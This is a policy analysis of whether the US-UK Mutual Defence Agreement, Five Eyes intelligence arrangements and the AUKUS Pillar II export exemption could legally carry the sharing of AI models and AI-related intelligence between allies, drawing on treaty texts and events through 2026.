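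The agreement must go through section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy or Defense secretary submits a draft to the president, who must approve it and make the security determination in writing. It then goes to Congress for sixty days of continuous session, where the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses examine it. It takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto such a resolution, Congress would normally need two-thirds majorities in both houses to block an agreement the president wants. Until 1985, Congress could block one with a concurrent resolution, which a president can't veto.

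The latest amendment took almost seven months from joint recommendation to entry into force, even though both governments wanted it and the partnership was already 66 years old. In the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2024), President Biden accepted the recommendation, which the two departments had made on 19 April 2024. The governments signed the amendment on 25 July, and it entered into force on 14 November, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2025).

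### What the agreement covers

Article II of the UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958) covers two kinds of information. The first is classified information that both governments agree is necessary for defence planning, training, assessing enemy capabilities, or developing compatible delivery systems or military reactors. The second is weapons information that the recipient needs to improve its own design and manufacturing, and the country providing it decides what is necessary after consulting the other.

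Article III let Britain buy one complete submarine reactor plant, with fuel for ten years. Neither country may transfer a nuclear weapon under the agreement. The recipient must protect what it receives at least as well as the 1958 security arrangements required, and the provider can restrict which categories of people see it.

Under originator control, the recipient needs the provider's permission to pass information to another country, unless the provider has told the recipient that this country has already received the same information. The 2024 amendment tightened this rule. If Britain, for example, wants to pass on American information, the United States must confirm before giving permission that it has met all the legal requirements for sharing it directly with the third country. Canada therefore can't get Restricted Data through Britain if US law bars the United States from sharing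 it with Canada directly.

In 1959 the governments added Article III bis, which covers transfers of non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons and of nuclear materials. Macmillan told the House of Commons that the amendment had to be before Congress for sixty days (Hansard, 1959). The transfer provisions had an end date, and in recent decades the governments renewed them every ten years.

Scientists do much of the daily work in joint working groups, which a defence minister described in Hansard as the "focal points for technical exchanges". Their subjects have included warhead physics, nuclear materials, computational technology and the development of weapon codes, the programs that simulate how a warhead behaves. According to another answer in Hansard, the groups met 61 times in Britain and 120 times in the United States in 2001, and those at one meeting included the three main US weapons laboratories,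 Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) removed the end date from Article III bis. In the motion *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), 27 MPs objected that Parliament would lose a regular occasion to review the agreement. Some MPs also argued that the extension broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The Ministry of Defence rejects this in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, arguing that the MDA does not transfer weapons or control over them.

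The government now calls the agreement "enduring", but either government can still end the information article. The 1958 text allows this on a year's notice, at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year term after that, and the 2024 amendment did not change this clause.

### Could it carry AI?

The US and UK could use the MDA to share AI built for nuclear work, but not a general-purpose model for general use. Neither the 1958 text nor the 2024 amendment mentions AI, so the answers below are inferences from the wording.

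| AI system or information | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on warhead simulations to predict how parts age | Yes | Weapons information, and close to what the joint working groups already exchange |
| Model that helps to detect smuggled nuclear material | Very likely | The 2024 text adds nuclear threat reduction |
| Assessment of a rival's use of AI in warhead design | Very likely | Article II covers judging enemy nuclear capabilities |
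| General-purpose model used only by British warhead designers | Arguable | The purpose fits, but the model itself isn't about nuclear weapons |
| The same model used across the British government | No | Most of the uses have nothing to do with atomic energy |
| Method for training general-purpose models | Almost certainly not | It's hard to show that warhead work needs it |

The agreement defines classified information to include data, materials, services "or any other matter", which is broad enough for model weights and probably for access to a model on American servers. Computing is already part of the relationship, and the U.S. Department of Energy lists modelling, design and information technology infrastructure among its current priorities. The United States and Britain no longer test warheads by exploding them, so their designers depend heavily on simulation, and neural networks would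 be a natural addition.

The difficult cases depend on the phrase "other related" in the new Article II. The article covers "Atomic Information", meaning information that the United States treats as Restricted Data or a related category, and the British equivalent. It now also covers "other related" classified information and some unclassified and export-controlled technology. A British official could argue that this includes any secret AI tool useful for nuclear defence planning, even if the information is ordinary Secret rather than Restricted Data.

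The narrower reading looks stronger. The information must still be related to Atomic Information and necessary for one of the listed purposes, and the definition of classified information covers only matter "within the scope of this Agreement". The Ministry of Defence also told Parliament that the changes to the article reflected updated terminology and classification language, which suggests that they were not meant to open a new channel for sharing US technological secrets in general.

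Suppose Britain used the MDA to ask for Lantern, the invented flaw-finding model. Under the 2024 amendment, the listed purposes include the security of the "nuclear security enterprise", which for Britain means the sites, technology and workforce of its defence nuclear programme. Britain could plausibly ask for Lantern to protect the networks at Aldermaston, where it designs and maintains its warheads. It couldn't use Lantern to check the tax office's software, because the agreement restricts anything shared under it to defence purposes. The request would still have to pass the normal US disclosure process, since Article II now says expressly that each country applies its own internal procedures.

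The rules on inventions would also cause trouble. If the British government makes an invention that uses or derives from American information, it must generally give the United States the American rights to it and a free licence for government use worldwide. This is manageable when the information is a warhead drawing. But a scientist might use a general-purpose model every day for all kinds of research, and the United States could arguably claim rights in anything invented with the model's help.

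The two governments have amended the MDA ten times and could try to add AI to it. But sections 91 and 144, the American legal authority for the agreement, authorise cooperation only on atomic energy, so they would not cover AI outside nuclear work. A separate agreement would be simpler, and the MDA explicitly allows exchanges under other arrangements.

### Why a new secrecy law would need its own exception

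If Congress created an AI equivalent of Restricted Data, it would have little precedent to draw on. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, found that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes to have set up a programme to restrict information.

Section 144's exceptions and the MDA cover only nuclear information, so they wouldn't apply to the new category. A general security agreement wouldn't help either, because it doesn't authorise sharing. If the new law copied the 1946 penalties, an American official who briefed a British colleague could be committing a crime, even if both governments had agreed to the briefing. When a statute conflicts with an earlier international agreement, American courts generally follow the statute.

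So Congress would have to write an exception for allies into the law, preferably from the start. After 1946, Congress took five years to pass the first narrow exception and twelve to pass a useful one. In AI, even a one-year interruption could leave British testers knowing nothing about several generations of models.

Sharing with allies would be easier if AI were classified by executive order, because the order already allows foreign disclosure and officials could start reviewing requests at once. But a president can change policy quickly, as President Trump did when he rescinded NSM-25. An exception written into a statute would be harder to obtain, but also harder to revoke. Britain might well rank a statute with such an exception first, an executive order second, and a statute without an exception last.

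### Australia's submarines

AUKUS shows that the Atomic Energy Act also allows nuclear cooperation with a country that has no nuclear weapons. In November 2021 the United States, Britain and Australia signed an agreement to exchange naval nuclear propulsion information, so that Australia could work out how to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. A broader agreement, signed in August 2024 and in force since January 2025, replaced it and also allows transfers of reactors, equipment and nuclear material. Britain and Australia have since made their own submarine agreement, listed in the Welsh Parliament's *International agreements relating to defence*.

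Australia has made no progress towards a bomb, but the law doesn't require any for sharing reactor data (section 144c(2)) or transferring reactors and their fuel (section 91). Australia still had to be a contributing ally, and each agreement needed a presidential determination and review by Congress. Australia's access came 63 years after the first submarine reactor deal with Britain, so the law's permission was hardly enough on its own.

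An AI law could make a similar distinction. Congress might let trusted allies use a secret model, or run it on an approved site, without having to show that they could build one. It could allow the sharing of training methods only with allies that already had serious programmes of their own. Neither AUKUS agreement would permit sharing such a model today unless the model concerned naval reactors.

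### Where the analogy breaks down

Britain had something valuable to offer. Its scientists had started the work, and by 1958 they had designs of their own to compare with American ones. Britain also provided bases for American aircraft. Whether the exchange has been equal since then is harder to say. According to the UK Parliament transcript, when a House of Lords committee asked in 2024 whether the MDA had been a one-way street, Joe Pitt-Rashid, answering for the British side, pointed to the scientific expertise at Aldermaston. The regular joint meetings suggest that American scientists benefit too, but the number of meetings doesn't measure how much.

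An ally would offer different things in AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and could find dangers that American testers miss. Allied intelligence services and armed forces hold data that the United States lacks, and some allies could provide electricity and sites for data centres. The closest equivalent to uranium is probably the machinery and parts for making advanced chips, for which the United States depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. None of those countries belongs to the Five Eyes, so a bargain based on scarce supplies might favour a different set of allies.

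Britain's position is also weaker because much of its knowledge of how to build frontier models is inside American-owned Google DeepMind. The scientists who knew how to build Britain's bomb, by contrast, worked for the government, which could trade what they knew. Washington may feel it already has access to DeepMind's knowledge and needn't give the British government much for it.

A "substantial progress" test would also work differently for AI. Few countries could build a bomb in the 1950s, because it took huge plants and scarce materials, so the test admitted Britain without encouraging many others to try. Advanced AI is also expensive, but private companies in several countries already train capable models. If allies had to build one to qualify, the test would encourage them to compete in developing advanced AI. An ally that chose not to could buy a foreign model or use one that anyone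 can download, and Washington would have lost some influence by keeping its AI secret while protecting rather little.

Nuclear materials also suit legal controls better than software does. Under the 2024 amendment, if American material is mixed with British material, Britain may pass on some of the mixture as long as it keeps an equivalent amount. That works for uranium because it can be weighed. If Britain trained a model partly on the answers of a classified American one, it would have no equivalent amount to keep. The two governments would have to agree in advance whether the new model counted as British and what Britain could do with it.

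## The intelligence route: Five Eyes sharing

The Mutual Defence Agreement covers only nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain. The Five Eyes partnership also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it deals with foreign intelligence, which can include a good deal about AI. It began with the UKUSA Agreement, which American and British authorities signed on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime work on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). The NSA now does this work for the United States and GCHQ for Britain.

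The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* includes many of the early texts, the latest from 1961. The agency's press release *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) called the agreement the continuing foundation of signals intelligence cooperation with Britain. Any newer appendices are still secret, so they may contain rules on AI that outsiders don't know about.

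### What the partners promise to share

People often say that the Five Eyes share everything. The early texts promise a lot, but not that. One of the fullest is a redraft from October 1956, in the NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955). NSA and GCHQ representatives had agreed it only informally, but they kept their changes to the old wording to a minimum. The main rules, including those in an appendix on Commonwealth countries, are:

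| What | Normal rule | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Products, such as intercepted messages, decrypts and translations | Each side sends them without waiting for a request | One side may ask for an exception, but the other must agree |
| Methods and techniques, such as a way to break a cipher | Each side shares them | Either side alone, if it notifies the other and describes what it is withholding |
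| One side's material that the other wants to pass to Canada, Australia or New Zealand | The side that produced it must consent | The side that produced it |
| Signals intelligence dealings with any other country | Both sides must agree first | Either side |

The rule on products is far more generous than the Pentagon's case-by-case disclosure. Each side also tells the other about its priorities and facilities, including planned ones. But a party may withhold a method whenever its "special interests" require it, a term that could cover almost anything. The NSA has also released a November 1945 draft that already contains this clause, so both governments wanted the exception from the start.

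If the NSA trained a model that could break a foreign government's cipher, the decrypted messages would be products, and GCHQ should receive them. The model itself looks more like a method, so the NSA could withhold it as long as it told GCHQ enough to convey the model's significance. The NSA would judge how much was enough. Britain would still know that the model existed, which the foreign disclosure rules don't guarantee.

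In 1950 the two governments adopted a similar rule for classified military information in general. In the policy statement, published by the Office of the Historian, they promise a "full and frank interchange", but either government can exempt newly developed fields by giving notice. Frontier AI would be an obvious candidate for exemption, if the governments still apply the policy.

The partnership also doesn't completely bar its members from spying on each other. The NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), an extract from a draft directive that Edward Snowden leaked, describes policies under which Britain and the United States could each act alone to intercept the communications of the other's citizens. A draft doesn't prove that either country did so, but a British laboratory shouldn't assume that the partnership protects its communications from interception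 by allies.

### The other three partners, and everyone else

The 1956 text didn't treat Canada, Australia and New Zealand as third parties, although they were not parties to it. Canada also had its own agreement with the United States, whose 1949 version followed UKUSA very closely, according to *CANUSA Agreement, Appendix B* (2016).

The appendix on Commonwealth countries, as the NSA released it, gave Canada, Australia and New Zealand less than Britain got. They received technical material only if the director of the NSA or GCHQ judged it relevant to their work. The NSA and Australia's signals agency, which then also had British and New Zealand staff, were supposed to exchange everything on agreed tasks, but either could choose to withhold material in special circumstances. If a similar relevance test still applies, an AI model for reading one country's naval signals might go to Canada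 and not to New Zealand.

The agreement gave third parties no rights. Neither the United States nor Britain could tell them about it without the other's consent, and each had to share with the other the results of any dealings with them. Under the 1956 wording, Britain would generally have needed American agreement before working with France or Japan on signals intelligence, including on an AI tool it had built itself.

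### The defence scientists' forum

The same five countries have a separate forum for defence science, The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). It came out of the October 1957 meeting in Washington where Macmillan sought nuclear cooperation from Eisenhower and the two leaders also agreed to pool scientific work more widely. Canada joined almost at once, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. TTCP does not cover nuclear weapons.

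In The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), government scientists from the Five Eyes countries meet in specialist groups to compare research, divide up problems and run joint trials. They have already worked on military AI. TTCP would suit methods for testing military models, or research into why such models fail, and it includes Canada and New Zealand, which AUKUS leaves out. But it is for research rather than finished equipment, and American scientists can share only what their disclosure officials allow. TTCP also has no power to make a company hand over its model.

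### Which AI matter fits

Intelligence on model theft fits Five Eyes sharing best. If GCHQ intercepted foreign hackers discussing an attack on an American laboratory, sending the messages to the NSA would be routine. The Five Eyes already issue joint warnings about such threats. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 they warned that Chinese military intelligence was posing as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn to reach people with access to secrets. China rejected the accusation. In February, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges from thousands of accounts.

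Getting such intelligence to the company at risk is harder. The 1956 text required each side to get the other's consent before giving signals intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. A warning that helps DeepMind block a hacker probably isn't commercial exploitation, but a report on how a Chinese rival trains its models might well be. If the intelligence was American, originator control would require GCHQ to ask the NSA for permission in both cases.

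The UKUSA agreement covers foreign communications, so findings about the hacking ability of an American company's model don't quite fit its wording. But the agencies already tell each other about new hacking tools and software flaws, and such findings aren't very different.

The agencies have long shared tools too. Under the 1956 text, one agency could give, lend, sell or rent a device to the other, or simply make it available. The last option resembles giving access to a model on American servers. The drafters also considered licence fees, since the receiving agency might owe royalties that the provider did not. If the NSA built a translation tool on a commercial model, GCHQ might therefore need its own contract with the model's developer. The NSA could also refuse to share the tool, as it could with any other technique.

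A private company's weights fit the agreement poorly, because it covers what the agencies acquire or produce in their intelligence work, and the company made the weights for its own business. If the NSA has a copy for testing, the company will presumably have limited what the NSA may do with it. The weights are also harder to share because they have so many uses. GCHQ learns about one conversation from a decrypted message, but it could use a general-purpose model for thousands of jobs unrelated to intelligence, and a leak could destroy much of the model's commercial value. Weights that an agency stole from a hostile laboratory would fit the agreement better, because they'd be closer to captured enemy equipment.

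### The June 2026 statement

On 22 June 2026, senior officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain had one signatory each, and the United States had two, from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The officials expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, plan for breaches and use AI in their own defence.

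Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. Eight days after the warning, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, quoted its line about months in her speech *Agents of change*, arguing that the financial system had to fix software flaws quickly.

The Financial Times, quoted by Berger, complained that the statement didn't make clear what Western governments themselves were doing to make their countries safer. The complaint seems fair, since the statement didn't commit any government to sharing models, test results or anything else. It urged organisations to defend themselves with AI in the same month that a US export directive barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two of the most capable models.

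So the five agencies could agree on a public warning while another part of the US government was deciding, without them, what allied defenders could use. The signatories had the authority to give advice, but apparently none of them could promise an ally access to an American company's model.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Some attacks found by AI have been published openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and allied governments could read about them at the same time as everyone else.

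In December the weaknesses did affect systems in use, and the companies told the US government first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

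Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He declined to identify the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

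Anthropic said it had shared research with the US government, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), but the NSA gave no details of the discoveries.

The classified channel was fast enough for Britain to back the American announcement within a day. The public record does not show when the companies told the NSA, or how long the NSA then waited to tell Britain. That wait could have been hours or weeks, and it matters more to Britain's security than the time between the American and British statements.

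The US government decided what the public would learn, and British officials respected that decision, as originator control requires. They therefore couldn't tell British banks and hospitals which algorithms were weak. Whitehouse's confidence that the discovery was valid suggests that British experts had seen enough to check it, although they may have relied on the NSA's word. The UKUSA distinction between products and methods would allow either, since the NSA could report the weakness and withhold the technique for exploiting it.

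Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the NSA supervises models before their release in a way that resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Officials have reportedly turned down or withdrawn several models. If the report is right, the NSA will often learn of a dangerous capability before GCHQ does, unless the companies also brief Britain.

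The NSA's authority to deal with allies on such matters comes partly from a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 known as NSPM-12. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) makes the NSA director responsible for foreign liaison on cryptography and cybersecurity. The director may give foreign governments information, services and support, and may sign agreements with them, but must coordinate any agreement with affected agencies. Liaison with a foreign intelligence service, such as GCHQ, also requires coordination with the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director.

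This authority is useful for AI but narrow, because it concerns only national security systems, the government's classified, military and intelligence networks. The NSA could probably use it to warn Britain that a model had broken a cipher used on those networks, or to provide a tool for protecting them. Using it to give the British government a general-purpose model for everyday work would be hard to justify.

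### How sharing stops

Under the 1956 text, either party to UKUSA can end the agreement at any time by giving notice. In practice, governments have cut off particular kinds of intelligence and continued the rest of the partnership.

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. In early 1985 it refused a visit by the USS Buchanan because the United States wouldn't say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Washington stopped most of the intelligence it had been sending and in 1986 suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand. Britain, Australia and Canada kept sharing intelligence, but they couldn't pass on American material. The journalist Nicky Hager, in *Secret Power* (1996), documented that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with the NSA throughout the dispute. The agency opened a new satellite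 interception station in 1989.

Two restrictions on sharing reported in 2025 were narrower. In July, according to CBS News, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered agencies to mark intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which barred them from sharing it with the other four partners. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. British officials reportedly believed that American strikes on the boats were illegal and didn't want to be complicit in them. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

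An official could cut off AI intelligence in the same way, by changing the marking on that subject alone. Britain could retaliate by withholding its own findings, as it reportedly did over the Caribbean, but that would leave both countries knowing less about dangerous models.

### Who oversees the sharing

Critics object that officials can make important decisions under these arrangements without the public, or most legislators, knowing. GCHQ didn't officially acknowledge the UKUSA Agreement until 2006, sixty years after it was signed, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. In February 2015 a British tribunal found that the rules for handling private communications obtained from the NSA had been unlawful, because the public had known too little about the safeguards. Campaigners brought the case only after Snowden's leaks in 2013.

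Supporters reply that oversight is secret because publicity would expose sources and methods. A committee of Parliament and independent commissioners examine the British agencies' work, congressional committees examine that of the American agencies, and watchdogs from the five countries also meet. Supporters can cite the tribunal's ruling against the government as evidence that this oversight works. They can also point to the need for speed, since neither government could have sought a vote before the NSA warned Britain about a broken cipher.

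The reply is convincing for urgent warnings, when a public debate would mostly help attackers. It is less convincing for a lasting arrangement, such as GCHQ coming to depend on a secret American model. Parliament could reasonably ask what that would cost and what would happen if Washington withdrew the model, and ministers could answer without revealing how it works. The Mutual Defence Agreement already allows this kind of scrutiny, because its text and amendments are public even though nearly everything exchanged under it is secret.

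## The defence-technology route: AUKUS Pillar II and its export exemption

The Five Eyes arrangements cover intelligence and defence research. The United States, Britain and Australia use AUKUS Pillar II to build military equipment together. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists Pillar II's fields as quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and autonomy and artificial intelligence.

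Pillar II rests mainly on statements by leaders and ministers. Its most important legal text is probably an American export rule that lets approved companies in the three countries exchange most military technology without a licence. Read closely, the rule may exempt a secret general-purpose model more easily than a model for hunting submarines, which is what the partners most want to share.

### Trials and shared algorithms

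The partners held their first joint AI trial at Upavon, in southern England, in April 2023. Drones from the three countries flew as one swarm and used AI to find and track military vehicles. According to the British announcement, the teams retrained models while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between countries. The trial is the nearest public precedent for sharing a model, although each model did one narrow job.

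In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced shared algorithms for finding submarines. The partners were putting them on several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft, which all three countries fly. The algorithms process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors dropped from aircraft to listen for submarines. The ministers did not say how many more submarines the aircraft could now find.

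Most of the later trials have been naval and belong to a series called Maritime Big Play. US Indo-Pacific Command describes a three-week trial of autonomous and networked systems in Australia in 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025) reports that by October 2024 the partners could remotely control each other's uncrewed systems. In July 2025 they and Japan used underwater sound signals to assign tasks to an uncrewed vehicle. GovConExec's *AUKUS Partners, Japan Test Underwater Communication at Talisman Sabre* reports that in the same exercise, operators at Jervis Bay in Australia handed control of a very large underwater vehicle based in Britain back to the British.

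The aims for 2026 were shared command-and-control software and a common baseline for using autonomous equipment (Royal Navy, *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes*, 2026). In February more than 200 people tested about 30 systems off Australia's east coast (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, 2026). On 13 September the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine, XV Excalibur, launched an unarmed Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026).

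The October trial off San Diego tested anti-submarine warfare, resupply under threat and fighting on the seabed. Britain led the anti-submarine part and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets. A small British company, DAS, showed software that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves when they lose contact with their operators, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026).

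The published accounts list equipment and participants but rarely give measured results, so it's hard to judge how good any of this AI is. They show that the three armed forces can connect their systems and accept commands from each other's software. That experience is useful for running an American model on British or Australian equipment, but it doesn't show whether the US government would let an ally hold a model valuable enough for others to want to steal.

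Some military AI work is also happening outside AUKUS. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced an AI and autonomy partnership between the UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) says the partnership covers protecting critical infrastructure and making the two countries' systems work together. The partnership doesn't include Australia.

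### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* says that each navy should be able to fit payloads from the other two. Britain is contributing £150 million, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026).

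Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) lists three payloads on which Britain has since taken the lead. One is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed picture of the seabed. The others are a sensor for finding submarines and a "non-kinetic effector", a device that affects a target without hitting it. The payloads should be available to all three navies from 2027. They are meant to detect and classify threats, and a vehicle out of radio contact has to do much of that with its own software, so AI will probably be part of the product.

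### The export exemption as a checklist

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of American defence articles and defence services. Defence articles include technical data as well as hardware, and defence services include helping a foreign company design a weapon. An exporter normally needs a licence from the State Department. In a defence act for 2024, Congress told the department to drop that requirement for Britain and Australia once their export controls were good enough. The department certified both countries in August 2024, and its interim rule, which introduced the exemption as section 126.7 of ITAR, took effect on 1 September. The final rule, the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), took effect on 30 December 2025.

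A transfer has to meet every condition below. The last column is an inference about how each would apply to a model's weights.

| Condition | What the rule requires | What it could mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The activity is to or within the physical territory of the three countries | A backup copy on a server in Ireland would break it |
| Parties | Each sender, recipient and broker is a registered US person, a national government department or an Authorized User | A company that hosts the weights may need approval too |
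| Item | The item isn't on the Excluded Technology List | The answer depends on what the model does, and perhaps on its training data |
| Value | The transfer stays within the thresholds for notifying Congress | It's hard to put a price on one copy |
| Manufacture | The transfer doesn't involve making significant military equipment abroad | Training a secret successor model might count |
| Notice | The sender tells recipients that US export law applies | Easy |
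| Records | The parties keep the records that ITAR requires for any exemption | Burdensome if each of the model's answers counts as a transfer |
| Secrecy | Classified items also meet each country's security rules | The site and staff need clearances |

An Authorized User is a British or Australian company or body that its own government and the US government have vetted for this trade. More than 700 had enrolled by the end of 2025. National government departments don't need to enrol. Any American company that has registered with the State Department and remains eligible can take part. The exemption covers a transaction only if every party to it qualifies.

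The Excluded Technology List sets out the defence articles and services that still need a licence or another authorisation. The US State Department checked licence requests for Britain and Australia over three months and found that the list would have excluded about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The law sets a target of 30 days for applications connected with government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

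The exemption's value limits copy the amounts above which the government must notify Congress of an arms sale. For close allies these have long been $25 million for major defence equipment and $100 million for most other items. The final rule keeps the limits on the grounds that the law requires them. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) reports that the defence act for 2026 ended the notification requirement for transfers under this exemption. An exporter would be wise to respect the limits until the State Department changes the rule.

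Classified items can be exported under the exemption, as the department confirmed when a company asked, but the exemption only removes the need for an export licence. The American sender must still follow the national industrial security manual, and British Authorized Users must meet their government's security standard. A foreign disclosure decision is also still required, because the exemption doesn't override other American rules. A model marked NOFORN can't go to a British company just because it is an Authorized User.

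Section 126.18(e) lets a British or Australian citizen who also holds another citizenship receive classified defence articles without a further licence. The person must belong to or regularly work for an Authorized User or a national government department, and must hold a clearance from any of the three governments equivalent to US Secret or higher. The interim rule, published in the Federal Register, also lifted ITAR's usual bans on particular countries for this group. A cleared engineer with British and Chinese citizenship could therefore qualify, but a French engineer in London without British or Australian citizenship could not.

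### What the final rule changed

Most of the August 2024 text is unchanged. The main addition is a second exemption for people who support the three countries' armed forces on site. The first exemption applies only within the partner countries, and companies had complained that they couldn't support the forces abroad without more paperwork. Now a contractor working alongside the Royal Navy in the Gulf, for example, can receive equipment there without a new licence. The equipment must originally have left the United States under a licence or other approval, and the Excluded Technology List still applies.

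The final rule also names British and Australian national government departments as eligible parties. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as an update to the definition of an Authorized User, but the rule's text puts the departments in a separate category. The dual-national rule now also covers those departments' employees. The State Department had fast-tracked every British and Australian application since September 2024, but it now fast-tracks only applications for exports that can't use an exemption.

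The department refused requests to extend the exemption to Canada, because Congress had provided only for Britain and Australia. Canada has an older exemption, but it covers only unclassified items. The department also declined to let Authorized Users pass unclassified equipment to NATO or other Five Eyes countries under a general licence. New Zealand would therefore need separate American permission to receive an AUKUS model from Australia.

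The Excluded Technology List didn't change, despite many comments. The department has promised to review it every year for the first five years. The list can't match the British and Australian lists exactly, because each country starts from a different list of controlled goods.

### The British and Australian reforms, and the 2007 treaties

Britain issued an Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations) in August 2024, which lets exporters send most defence goods and technology to approved recipients in Australia and the United States without individual licences. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created a licence-free environment for British and American partners but tightened the rules for almost everyone else, adding new offences that took effect on 1 March 2025. Under one of these, an Australian can break the law by giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside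 Australia, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The United States had asked for a rule like this because it didn't want its technology to leave an ally more easily than it left America.

The American demand has a precedent in Canada's exemption. The State Department narrowed that exemption in 1999 after what it called unauthorised exports of American defence articles, and widened it again in 2001 after Canada improved its controls. If an AUKUS partner lost model weights, Washington could presumably narrow the AUKUS exemption just as quickly.

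The partners had tried licence-free trade before. The United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, and they took effect in 2012 and 2013. Each created an "approved community" of companies that could exchange certain items without licences if they followed detailed rules on recipients, markings and records. Companies made little use of the treaties, partly because of those rules and partly because the treaties excluded long lists of technology. The treaties' scope also shrank when the Obama administration moved some of the items they covered from the State Department's controls to the Commerce Department's, according to the Congressional Research Service.

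The AUKUS exemption has the same basic design, with a vetted community and a list of exclusions. It is easier to use because it has no special marking rules. But its usefulness can again depend on what the list excludes, especially when the partners want to share new technology and officials are cautious about it.

### Is an AI model a defence article?

A model is a defence article only if the US Munitions List describes it. The list has 21 categories of weapons and related technology. It doesn't include general-purpose AI, but it does include software directly related to the items it describes, such as sonar, missiles and military codebreaking systems. A model trained to identify submarines for a navy is therefore almost certainly a defence article. A commercial chatbot falls under the Commerce Department's export rules instead, even if a navy uses it.

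Classifying the chatbot could bring it under ITAR. Category XVII of the Munitions List covers articles that the government has classified for national security reasons and that no other category describes. A lawfully classified general-purpose model would probably fall into this category, even if it was developed commercially. It would then be eligible for the AUKUS exemption, which it did not need and could not use while it was outside ITAR.

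The excluded list would then decide whether the exemption helped. The State Department's commentary on the final rule doesn't mention an exclusion for Category XVII as a whole, or for AI. An early draft would have excluded certain source code, but the department removed that entry in August 2024. Several of the remaining entries could still apply to a model with a particular purpose:

| Type of model | Probably excluded? | Relevant entry |
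|---|---|---|
| Sonar model that detects and identifies submarines | Yes, even if unclassified | Certain acoustic sensing systems and directly related technical data |
| Classified codebreaking model | Yes | Classified cryptographic and information security systems |
| Classified model for processing intercepted signals | Yes | Classified electronic systems for intelligence |
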